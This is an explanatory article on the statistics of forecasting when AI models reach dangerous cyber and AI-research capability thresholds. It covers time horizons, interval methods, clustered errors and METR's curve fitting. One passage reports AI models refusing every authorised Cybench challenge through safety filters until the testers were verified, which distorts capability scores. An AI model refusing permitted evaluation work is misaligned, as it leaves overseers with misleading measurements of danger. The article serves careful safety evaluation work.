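# Uncertainty in forecasts of when AI models will reach dangerous capability thresholds

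## How evaluation results become a predicted date

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some researchers go further and use the results to estimate when an AI model will first reach a dangerous level of such an ability. The estimate matters because safeguards take time to build. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks progress in hacking skill to help governments prepare, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

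Evaluators predict the date in five steps, and an error in an early step carries through to the predicted date. First, they have an AI model make several attempts, or runs, at each task in a set. Second, they count the passes to get a success rate for each task. Third, they combine the success rates into one capability score for that AI model. Fourth, they plot the scores of successive AI models against their release dates and fit a trend. Fifth, they extend the trend to find the date when it reaches a score that represents a dangerous level of capability.

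### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said, in a safety policy, that stronger safeguards are needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from a compute threshold, which is based on the computation used in training (the EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations), and from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled but that risk estimates are still too unreliable, so it recommends that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds. Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks, and developers were increasingly defining theirs by what an AI model can do.

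OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the wording. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is at the Critical level if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had by then begun to rewrite the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite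 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so these definitions may change.

That wording is too vague to plot as a line on a graph, because it doesn't define how many systems are "many" or how hardened is "hardened". OpenAI's staff could settle such questions for Astra, which already existed, by gathering evidence and running further evaluations, but a forecaster has to consider AI models that nobody has trained yet. The forecaster therefore needs a quantity that evaluators have measured on past AI models, and a value of that quantity to stand in for the threshold's wording.

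Even after a quantity has been measured, someone may still have to decide whether it crosses a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared the report with the policy and thought that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. She had to decide what "dramatic" means, and the 95% interval does not cover uncertainty about that definition.

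Researchers have tried different ways of linking test scores to danger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts, in which the experts translate scores on two hacking benchmarks into inputs for a risk calculation. AI-simulated experts do the same. METR's best-known forecast simply uses a round-number threshold, tasks that take a person a month. AISI declines to make the link and warns that its trend does not show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

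### The 50% time horizon

The best-known measure for such trends is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model is estimated to complete half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead, and is shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) because they found existing benchmarks unsuited to tracking progress over years. Many benchmarks consisted of artificial tasks. Designers had often chosen tasks that current AI models did poorly on, which biases any comparison with people. AI models also reached top scores so quickly that no single benchmark could place GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) on a common scale.

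AI capability can be measured on a scale of human working time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. Skilled people were timed on most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each AI model then attempted the tasks with a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. A curve fitted to the results gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

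A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It does not measure how long an AI model can work on its own, as a METR (2026) note clarifies. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, since it holds only for the kind of task in the test set. METR has changed that set more than once. Its newest results appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

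Researchers soon applied the measure to offensive cyber tasks, where the tester plays the attacker. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from a public hacking competition with more than 8,000 registered teams. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, arguing that hacking requires distinct skills and has its own safety implications. The research firm Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts for its 2026 version, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI uses the 80% horizon. It concedes that human time is an inexact predictor of an AI model's success, but keeps the measure because it tracks autonomy in a way that can show a trend. OpenAI's Critical level also depends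 on autonomy.

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the last step of the chain is short arithmetic. Write $H_0$ for the horizon on the trend at the starting date $t_0$, $H^*$ for the horizon that stands for the threshold, and $D$ for the doubling time. The trend then reaches the threshold at

$$t^* = t_0 + D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trend stands at 8 hours today and a forecaster has chosen 64 hours as the dangerous level. Reaching that level takes three doublings, so with a doubling time of five months, the predicted date is fifteen months away. Every input except the starting date is either an estimate (today's level and the doubling time) or a choice (the dangerous level).

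### Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and coverage

Forecasters give ranges for these dates, and different kinds of range are easy to confuse. A bus ride illustrates the difference. A commuter times her ride on ten mornings and gets an average of 30 minutes, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single ride from the average) of 5 minutes. We assume that the rides are independent and that their times follow a bell curve.

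A commuter who has timed ten rides may want to know the route's long-run average time. That average is a fixed but unknown number, and the range for it is a confidence interval. The standard formula gives about 26 to 34 minutes at the 95% level. The 95% describes the method. If many commuters each timed ten rides and computed a range this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true average.

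If she instead wants to know how long tomorrow's ride will take, she needs a prediction interval, which accounts for both uncertainty about the average and the variation of individual rides around it. This interval runs from about 18 to 42 minutes, three times as wide as the confidence interval. Timing a thousand rides would narrow the confidence interval to less than a minute, but the prediction interval would still run from roughly 20 to 40 minutes because individual rides would still vary.

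A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible length of tomorrow's ride. She can use it to find any prediction interval or the probability of a particular outcome, such as a 4 to 5% chance that the ride takes more than 40 minutes.

Coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contain the true value. Suppose someone makes a new 95% prediction interval for her ride time each morning for 200 mornings. If the ride time falls inside the interval 190 times, coverage is 95% and her intervals are calibrated. If it falls inside only 160 times, coverage is 80% and her intervals are too narrow. This can happen if she calculates the intervals from ten rides timed during the school holidays and then uses them to predict rides during term. She can apply the formula correctly and still get the wrong answer because road conditions have changed.

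In a capability forecast, the doubling time describes the average trend across AI models, while the next model's horizon is a single result that can fall above or below that trend. A predicted date can mean either when the fitted trend line reaches the threshold or when an actual AI model first does. These dates can differ, because a model well above the line reaches the threshold before the line does. A developer who has to have safeguards ready needs the second date.

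### Where the errors enter

In the order of the chain, a forecast can go wrong in these places:

1. Runs. An AI model may pass a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR makes six runs per task, so the observed success rate on a single task can take only seven values.
2. Tasks. The evaluators care about a whole kind of work and have a sample of it. AISI's longer horizons depend on just six tasks of eight hours or more, and six others might have been harder or easier for AI models.
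3. Task lengths. Two experts can take very different times over the same job. AISI timed people on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.
4. The choice of curve. Evaluators choose one equation to relate success to task length and another to carry the trend forward. Curves that agree over the observed years can separate soon after them: the early part of a curve that later levels off looks like an exponential, as METR points out.
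5. Few AI models. Kwa and colleagues had seven frontier AI models, those among the most capable of their time, from which to estimate the trend for 2024 and 2025.
6. Scatter. Individual AI models would lie above or below the trend even if evaluators could measure them perfectly.
7. A change of trend. Kwa and colleagues name three possible causes: new training methods for agents, limits on the growth of computing power, and AI models that speed up AI research.
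8. The meaning of the threshold. The chosen score may not correspond to the danger. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

Money can reduce the first three sources of uncertainty by paying for more runs, more tasks and more experts to time on those tasks. More AI models become available to test only as developers release them. Extra testing of today's AI models does little to reduce the last two sources, because one concerns the future and the other concerns how a test relates to the world outside it.

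### Observations that depend on one another

The usual formulas for intervals, like the commuter's, assume that each observation brings separate information. Evaluation results break this assumption at three levels.

Repeated runs of an AI model on the same task tend to have similar results. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A sixth run on a task that a model has already failed five times therefore adds little information.

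METR groups similar tasks into task families. One family asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an AI model that can build a small puzzle is more likely to be able to build a larger one. If the test set happens to include a family that suits AI models, several tasks raise the score together.

At the third level, the scores of different AI models are not independent. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon rises. Kwa and colleagues report that the errors of their horizons are highly correlated for this reason. Some models are also closely related. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the second a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of the first. A forecaster learns less about the pace of the whole field from two such results than from the results of two developers working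 separately.

In the study by Kwa and colleagues, each AI model has about 1,360 runs, eight on each of 170 tasks. But 97 of the tasks belong to 46 families and another 66 belong to only five, and the trend is based on a dozen frontier AI models. Treating every run as a separate piece of evidence about how an AI model would do on new tasks gives an interval that is too narrow.

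## How precisely a few runs measure a success rate

If an AI model passes a task in four of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 40%. But a forecaster needs the model's underlying chance of passing on any one attempt, which is still very uncertain after ten attempts.

### Independent runs

Suppose that every run has the same chance $p$ of success and that the runs are independent, so one result does not change the odds of the next. A single pass-or-fail run has variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and $p$:

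$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the observed rate instead. For four passes in ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of 15 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 10% to 70%. Halving its width would take four times as many runs.

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the bell curve. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent results approximately follows this curve, but the approximation is poor when runs are few or when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. For example, an AI model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of failing all of its first ten runs. The observed rate and the estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval is the single point 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the AI model can never pass. Over all possible outcomes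 of ten runs, this supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time.

Better intervals have existed since the 1920s. To find the Wilson score interval, take each candidate value of $p$, work out the standard error it implies, and keep the candidate if the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If $k$ of the $n$ runs pass, the values that survive run between

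$$\frac{k+z^2/2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

This interval never goes below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width even when every run fails.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which the observed number of passes, or fewer, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the value at which that number of passes, or more, would have the same probability. The interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

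A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, the plausibility assigned to each value of $p$ before any testing. If all values from 0 to 1 start out equally plausible, the plausibility of $p$ after $k$ passes in $n$ runs follows the beta distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

For ten runs, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 0 passes | 1 pass | 5 passes |
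|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −9% to 29% | 19% to 81% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 2% to 40% | 24% to 76% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 31% | 0.3% to 45% | 19% to 81% |
| Bayesian (beta) | 0.2% to 28% | 2% to 41% | 23% to 77% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated benchmarks with known success rates to see how often such intervals contain the true rate. (CLT stands for central limit theorem, LLM for large language model.) They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 simulated benchmarks. They repeated the exercise five times with different random seeds.

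Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller benchmarks. The simple bootstrap, which redraws the observed results with replacement and recomputes the rate each time, also did badly. After ten straight failures, it shows no uncertainty, because every redraw is also ten failures. Wilson and beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four benchmark sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. The beta intervals had an advantage, because their prior matched the way Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates. When the true rates came from narrower distributions, the beta intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, which errs on the side of caution.

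*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated pass-or-fail scores and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 results, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals contained it between 94.6% and 96% of the time throughout. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that coverage for Wilson intervals could fall as low as 89%, with 11 results and a true rate of 95%. But evaluators with few runs still have little reason to use the textbook formula, since Wilson intervals need no more data.

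### When an AI model never succeeds

Evaluators may test a dangerous ability a handful of times and never see it. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in $3/n$ is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and the approximation is too high for very small $n$. With six runs per task, METR's usual number, a model that fails every run could still plausibly have a success rate of up to 39%. Ten failures in ten runs lower the bound to 26%, thirty in thirty lower it to just under 10%, and reaching 1% takes about 300. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% error probability is at the upper end. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval in the table puts only 2.5% there, so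 its upper limit for ten failures is higher, at 31%.

A low upper bound on the success rate can still be worrying if an attacker can retry. Suppose an AI model fails all of 100 runs, so that a success rate of 3% remains plausible. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The same calculation applies to any number of runs, so a test with no successes gives little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many attempts as the evaluators did and needs to succeed only once. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) describes a related difficulty in estimating the share of problems that an AI model can ever solve. Test results set a useful lower limit on that share, but the upper limit stays near 100% even if some problems remain unsolved, because the AI model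 may have a small chance of solving each of them.

The bound also applies only to the task the AI model attempted. A hundred failures at breaking into one server provide almost no evidence about whether the model could break into a server with a different flaw. To draw a conclusion about a whole kind of work, the evaluator has to account for differences between tasks.

### Runs within tasks and tasks within families

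Suppose a test has $F$ task families, $T$ tasks in each family and $R$ runs on each task. The result of one run, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is a sum of four parts:

$$Y_{ftr}=\mu+a_f+b_{ft}+e_{ftr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the AI model's average success rate over the whole kind of work, which is what the evaluator wants to know. $a_f$ is how much easier or harder family $f$ is than average for this AI model, $b_{ft}$ is the further difference for task $t$ within the family, and $e_{ftr}$ is the chance variation in run $r$. The variances of these three terms are $\sigma^2_F$, $\sigma^2_T$ and $\sigma^2_R$.

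Now average all the runs. Each family term is shared by all the runs in its family, so the average contains only $F$ separate draws of $a_f$, however many runs there are. It contains $FT$ separate draws of $b_{ft}$ and $FTR$ of $e_{ftr}$. Averaging independent draws divides their variance by their number, and the variances of unrelated terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2_F}{F}+\frac{\sigma^2_T}{FT}+\frac{\sigma^2_R}{FTR}.$$

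More runs shrink only the last term.

Take an invented test with 10 families, 4 tasks in each and 8 runs on each task, 320 runs in all. Let the family variance be 0.05, the task variance 0.12 and the run variance 0.08. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a pass-or-fail result when the overall success rate is 50%. The three terms are then

$$\frac{0.05}{10}+\frac{0.12}{40}+\frac{0.08}{320}=0.005+0.003+0.00025=0.00825,$$

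and the standard error is the square root, 9.1 percentage points. Had all 320 runs been independent, it would have been $\sqrt{0.25/320}$, or 2.8 points. The 95% interval around a 50% success rate therefore runs from 32% to 68%, where the naive formula gives 45% to 55%. Even 32% to 68% is a little optimistic. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the variances from only ten families, and the usual correction for this (a multiplier of 2.26 in place of 1.96) widens the interval to 29% to 71%.

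The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. Here it is $0.25/0.00825$, or about 30. The other 290 runs have bought almost nothing, and the table shows what different purchases would do:

| Families | Tasks per family | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 320 | 9.1 |
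| 10 | 4 | 16 | 640 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 640 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 640 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 1 | 8 | 320 | 6.7 |

Doubling the runs per task lowers the standard error from 9.1 to 9.0, while doubling the number of families lowers it to 6.4. The test in the last row has 40 tasks and 320 runs, like the original, but each task comes from a different family, which lowers the standard error to 6.7. That test may take more work to build, since varying an existing task is easier than inventing a new one.

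Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between groups. In the example, 0.17 of the 0.25 lies between tasks (family and task variance together), so two runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.68. Two runs on different tasks from the same family share only the family term and have a correlation of 0.20. With one level of grouping, $m$ runs in each group and an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size has a simple form:

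$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures an evaluation's reliability with the intraclass correlation. A high value means that an AI agent behaves consistently from one attempt to the next.

Dependence between runs also weakens the zero-success bound. If an AI model fails all 320 runs, the bound is about 1% under the formula for independent runs. But if the model always either succeeds at every task in a family or fails them all, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, and the model could still be able to do the tasks in up to 26% of families.

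### The same tasks or new ones

The standard error of 9.1 points includes family and task variance, which matter for predicting success on new tasks. An evaluator predicting the result of rerunning the same AI model on the same 40 tasks can ignore both, because the tasks will not change. Only run variance remains, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. The formula for 320 independent runs gives 2.8 points, which is too large for predicting a rerun and far too small for predicting success on new tasks.

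*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, found the same two errors in simulations. It simulated five runs on each of 99 tasks, imitating the task-to-task variation of real AI models, and pooled all 495 runs into one 95% Wilson interval. The interval was too wide for the success rate on those 99 tasks, which it contained almost every time, and too narrow for the average success rate over the wider population of tasks, which it contained only 60% to 72% of the time. An interval that accounted for the sampling of tasks as well as runs contained the population average about 95% of the time.

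Real reruns vary less than the pooled formula predicts. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in each of two separate sessions. It passed 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Across both sessions, it failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and passed all eight on 10, so chance could change the total only through the other 35. The standard error of one session's pass rate was 1.0 percentage points when calculated from the variation within tasks, compared with 1.75 from the pooled formula, which treats the runs as independent.

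A dangerous ability is rarely confined to the tasks in a test set, so a capability forecast needs the wider interval. It is not always clear which interval published error bars show. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, from statsforevals, quotes a label Anthropic puts on some of its results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and criticizes it for not making clear what Anthropic computed. If the resampling happens only within problems, the error bars leave out the variation between problems, which accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the invented example.

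### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't need to know the three variances in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a method from the social sciences to AI evaluation that estimates the effect of grouping directly from the scores. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. When questions come in groups, or clusters, the standard error of the average score $\bar s$ over $n$ questions becomes

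$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The triple sum takes every pair of questions in the same cluster $c$, multiplies their scores' differences from the average, and adds up the products. If questions in a cluster tend to be all easy or all hard, most products are positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If all questions in a cluster have the same result, each cluster counts as one observation. An evaluator who runs each task several times and groups the tasks into families can use the family as the cluster, since pairs within a family include pairs of runs on the same task.

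Miller applied the formula to the results of Anthropic's AI models on three tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The effect of grouping varies between tests, so an evaluator has to check it for each one. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does these calculations.

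Miller also worked out when to stop repeating runs. If the success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $K$ runs per question multiply the single-run variance by $(1+2/K)/3$. Two runs cut the variance by a third and six runs by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. At six runs, the standard error is within about 15% of the minimum that more runs could achieve.

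Evaluators can eliminate the variance between runs by setting an AI model's temperature, which controls how much randomness it uses when it writes, to zero. A model that used to answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time then gets it right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which rerunning the same questions can't reduce. Changing the temperature also means that the evaluator is measuring a slightly different system.

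The clustered formula needs many clusters to work well. With a single cluster, for example, the distances from the average cancel out and the formula gives a standard error of almost zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated less extreme cases, in which the success rate varied between clusters by an amount that was itself drawn at random. When that amount was at its average, the correlation between two questions in the same cluster was one half.

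In these simulations, clustered standard errors still gave intervals with too little coverage when data were scarce. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also had too little coverage, because they treat every question as independent. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. That method had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of variation between clusters that the simulation used, and real task families may vary differently. Still, capability tests with a handful of task families are closer to this small-sample case than to the reading tests that Miller examined.

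### Runs that agree too often

The Bayesian method relies on the beta-binomial distribution, which is also useful for repeated runs on a single task. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which some coins are weighted towards heads and others towards tails, then tosses it six times. Each toss of that coin is independent, but an observer who doesn't know which coin was drawn will see six heads or six tails much more often than with fair coins. In an evaluation, each pairing of an AI model with a task is like a new coin from the bag, and each run is like a toss.

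In mathematical terms, the success rate $p$ for a pairing comes from a beta distribution with average $m$, and the runs are then independent with that rate:

$$p\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(m\varphi,\,(1-m)\varphi\big),\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same AI model on the same task. The number of passes in $n$ runs has variance $nm(1-m)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$. If the runs were independent, the variance would be only $nm(1-m)$. The factor in brackets reduces the effective sample size.

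If the average success rate is 50%, six independent runs all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. This rises to 29% if the correlation between runs, $\rho$, is one third, and to 45% if it is one half. Six runs then measure the average success rate as precisely as 2.3 independent runs would in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

In METR's data, an AI model's runs on the same task often all pass or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They fitted a curve that predicts an AI model's chance of success from the length of the task. If those predictions were correct and runs were independent, all the runs would have the same result in about 60% of sets, where a set is one AI model's runs on one task. That figure is high because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given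 AI model. In the data, the runs all had the same result in 83% of sets.

Repeated runs don't influence one another, so the extra agreement must come from something the curve leaves out. Tasks of similar length can be easy or hard for an AI model, as GPT-5's split results on tasks of about two hours show. The curve gives such tasks similar, middling chances of success, which is wrong for many of them, so the runs on each task agree more often than it predicts. Nguyen and Fithian therefore include a beta-binomial term, with one value of $\rho$ for all AI models, in their larger statistical model of task difficulty. This reduces the weight of pairings with many runs in the fit, because those runs repeat much of the same information.

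### Interval widths on a small hacking benchmark

Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges from four competitions, shows how wide the intervals are in practice. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave most AI models three runs at each challenge, 117 in total. To calculate intervals, they redrew challenges at random and kept the three runs on each challenge together. The table sets their intervals beside Wilson intervals that treat every run as independent:

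| AI model | Success rate | Wilson, all runs independent | Redrawing whole challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 88% to 97% | 87% to 99% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.3% | 79% to 91% | 77% to 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 66% to 81% | 62% to 86% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 35% to 53% | 30% to 58% |

DeepSeek v4 Pro had 114 runs and a lower spending limit, so its success rate is not directly comparable. The interval for Claude Opus 4.8 spans 25 percentage points, which implies that its 117 runs are about as informative as 48 independent runs. The interval may still be too narrow, because the bootstrap uses only 39 challenges and treats challenges from the same competition as unrelated. Kassianik and colleagues call the intervals descriptive checks and make no claim about a wider population of tasks.

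Comparisons between two AI models are more precise because both attempt the same challenges. A challenge that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so much of the uncertainty about the choice of challenges cancels out. Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason. For example, the intervals for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash overlap, but the interval for the difference between them, 1.7 to 15.4 percentage points, excludes zero. Paired comparisons help establish which AI model is better, but not how close either one is to a fixed threshold.

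Claude Fable 5 failed all 117 runs. The zero-success bound for independent runs would put its success rate below 3%, but the model refused every challenge before using any tools, and Kassianik and colleagues attribute the result to the developer's safety filter. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and scored 9.4%. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, the model scored 87.2% on the same challenges. Forecasters could not have predicted this score from an interval calculated on the first 117 runs. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole increase to the verification, because other conditions may also have changed between the two tests.

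## How task results become one capability score

An AI model that passes 60% of a set of hard tasks is more capable than one that passes 60% of a set of easy tasks, so a capability score has to account for task difficulty. METR's 50% time horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans. For the strongest AI models, reasonable choices about the fitted curve, the tasks and the human times can change the time horizon by a factor of two.

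### METR's fit

METR first turns each run into a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but others are scored on a scale, and for these METR sets a pass mark that reflects what people achieved. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve to the raw scores instead of the pass/fail results, the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two, because a model can average half marks on a task more easily than it can match a person in half its runs.

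The curve gives the AI model's chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a probability. The 50% horizon, $h$, is the task length $t$ at which the probability of success, $p$, is 1/2. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by $2^\beta$, so the odds halve when $\beta=1$ and fall by about a third when $\beta=0.6$.

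METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI model, by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. These are the values that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\big[S_i\ln p_i+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $S_i$ is the AI model's observed success rate on task $i$, $p_i$ is the success rate on the curve, and $n_i$ is the number of tasks in that task's family. The formula contains the success rate and not the number of runs, so a task with twelve runs counts no more than a task with six. The weight $w_i$ limits the influence of large families. A family of 20 similar tasks has a total weight of $20/\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, so it counts for more than one task but for far less than 20 unrelated ones.

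To find the horizon for any other success rate, solve the curve for $t$:

$$p\text{-horizon}=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. A small change in slope makes a large difference here. Take an AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.6, its 80% horizon is 71 minutes, and if $\beta$ is 0.8, it is 127 minutes. Yet the two curves are hard to tell apart from test results:

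| Task length | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 71% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 32% |

The example with $\beta=0.6$ is close to a real case. METR's corrected estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, a ratio of about ten. The ratio was between four and six for the AI models in the original study.

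Because the curve has only two parameters, results on hard tasks also affect the 80% horizon. If an AI model starts to pass some very long tasks, the best-fitting curve can become shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has become more capable. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR's Thomas Kwa recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with a large enough benchmark. METR had kept the two-parameter curve partly because it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters.

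### Failures on easy tasks

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), by Alexander Barry, examines how much such choices matter. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting code, which had subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ from the sum above. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a fit from following noise, but here it made every curve too shallow.

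A strong AI model passes most of the tasks in the set, so most of its results come from tasks shorter than its horizon. A shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty made the curve shallower, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong AI models. It tended to reduce the 50% horizons of weak models and generally lowered 80% horizons. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%.

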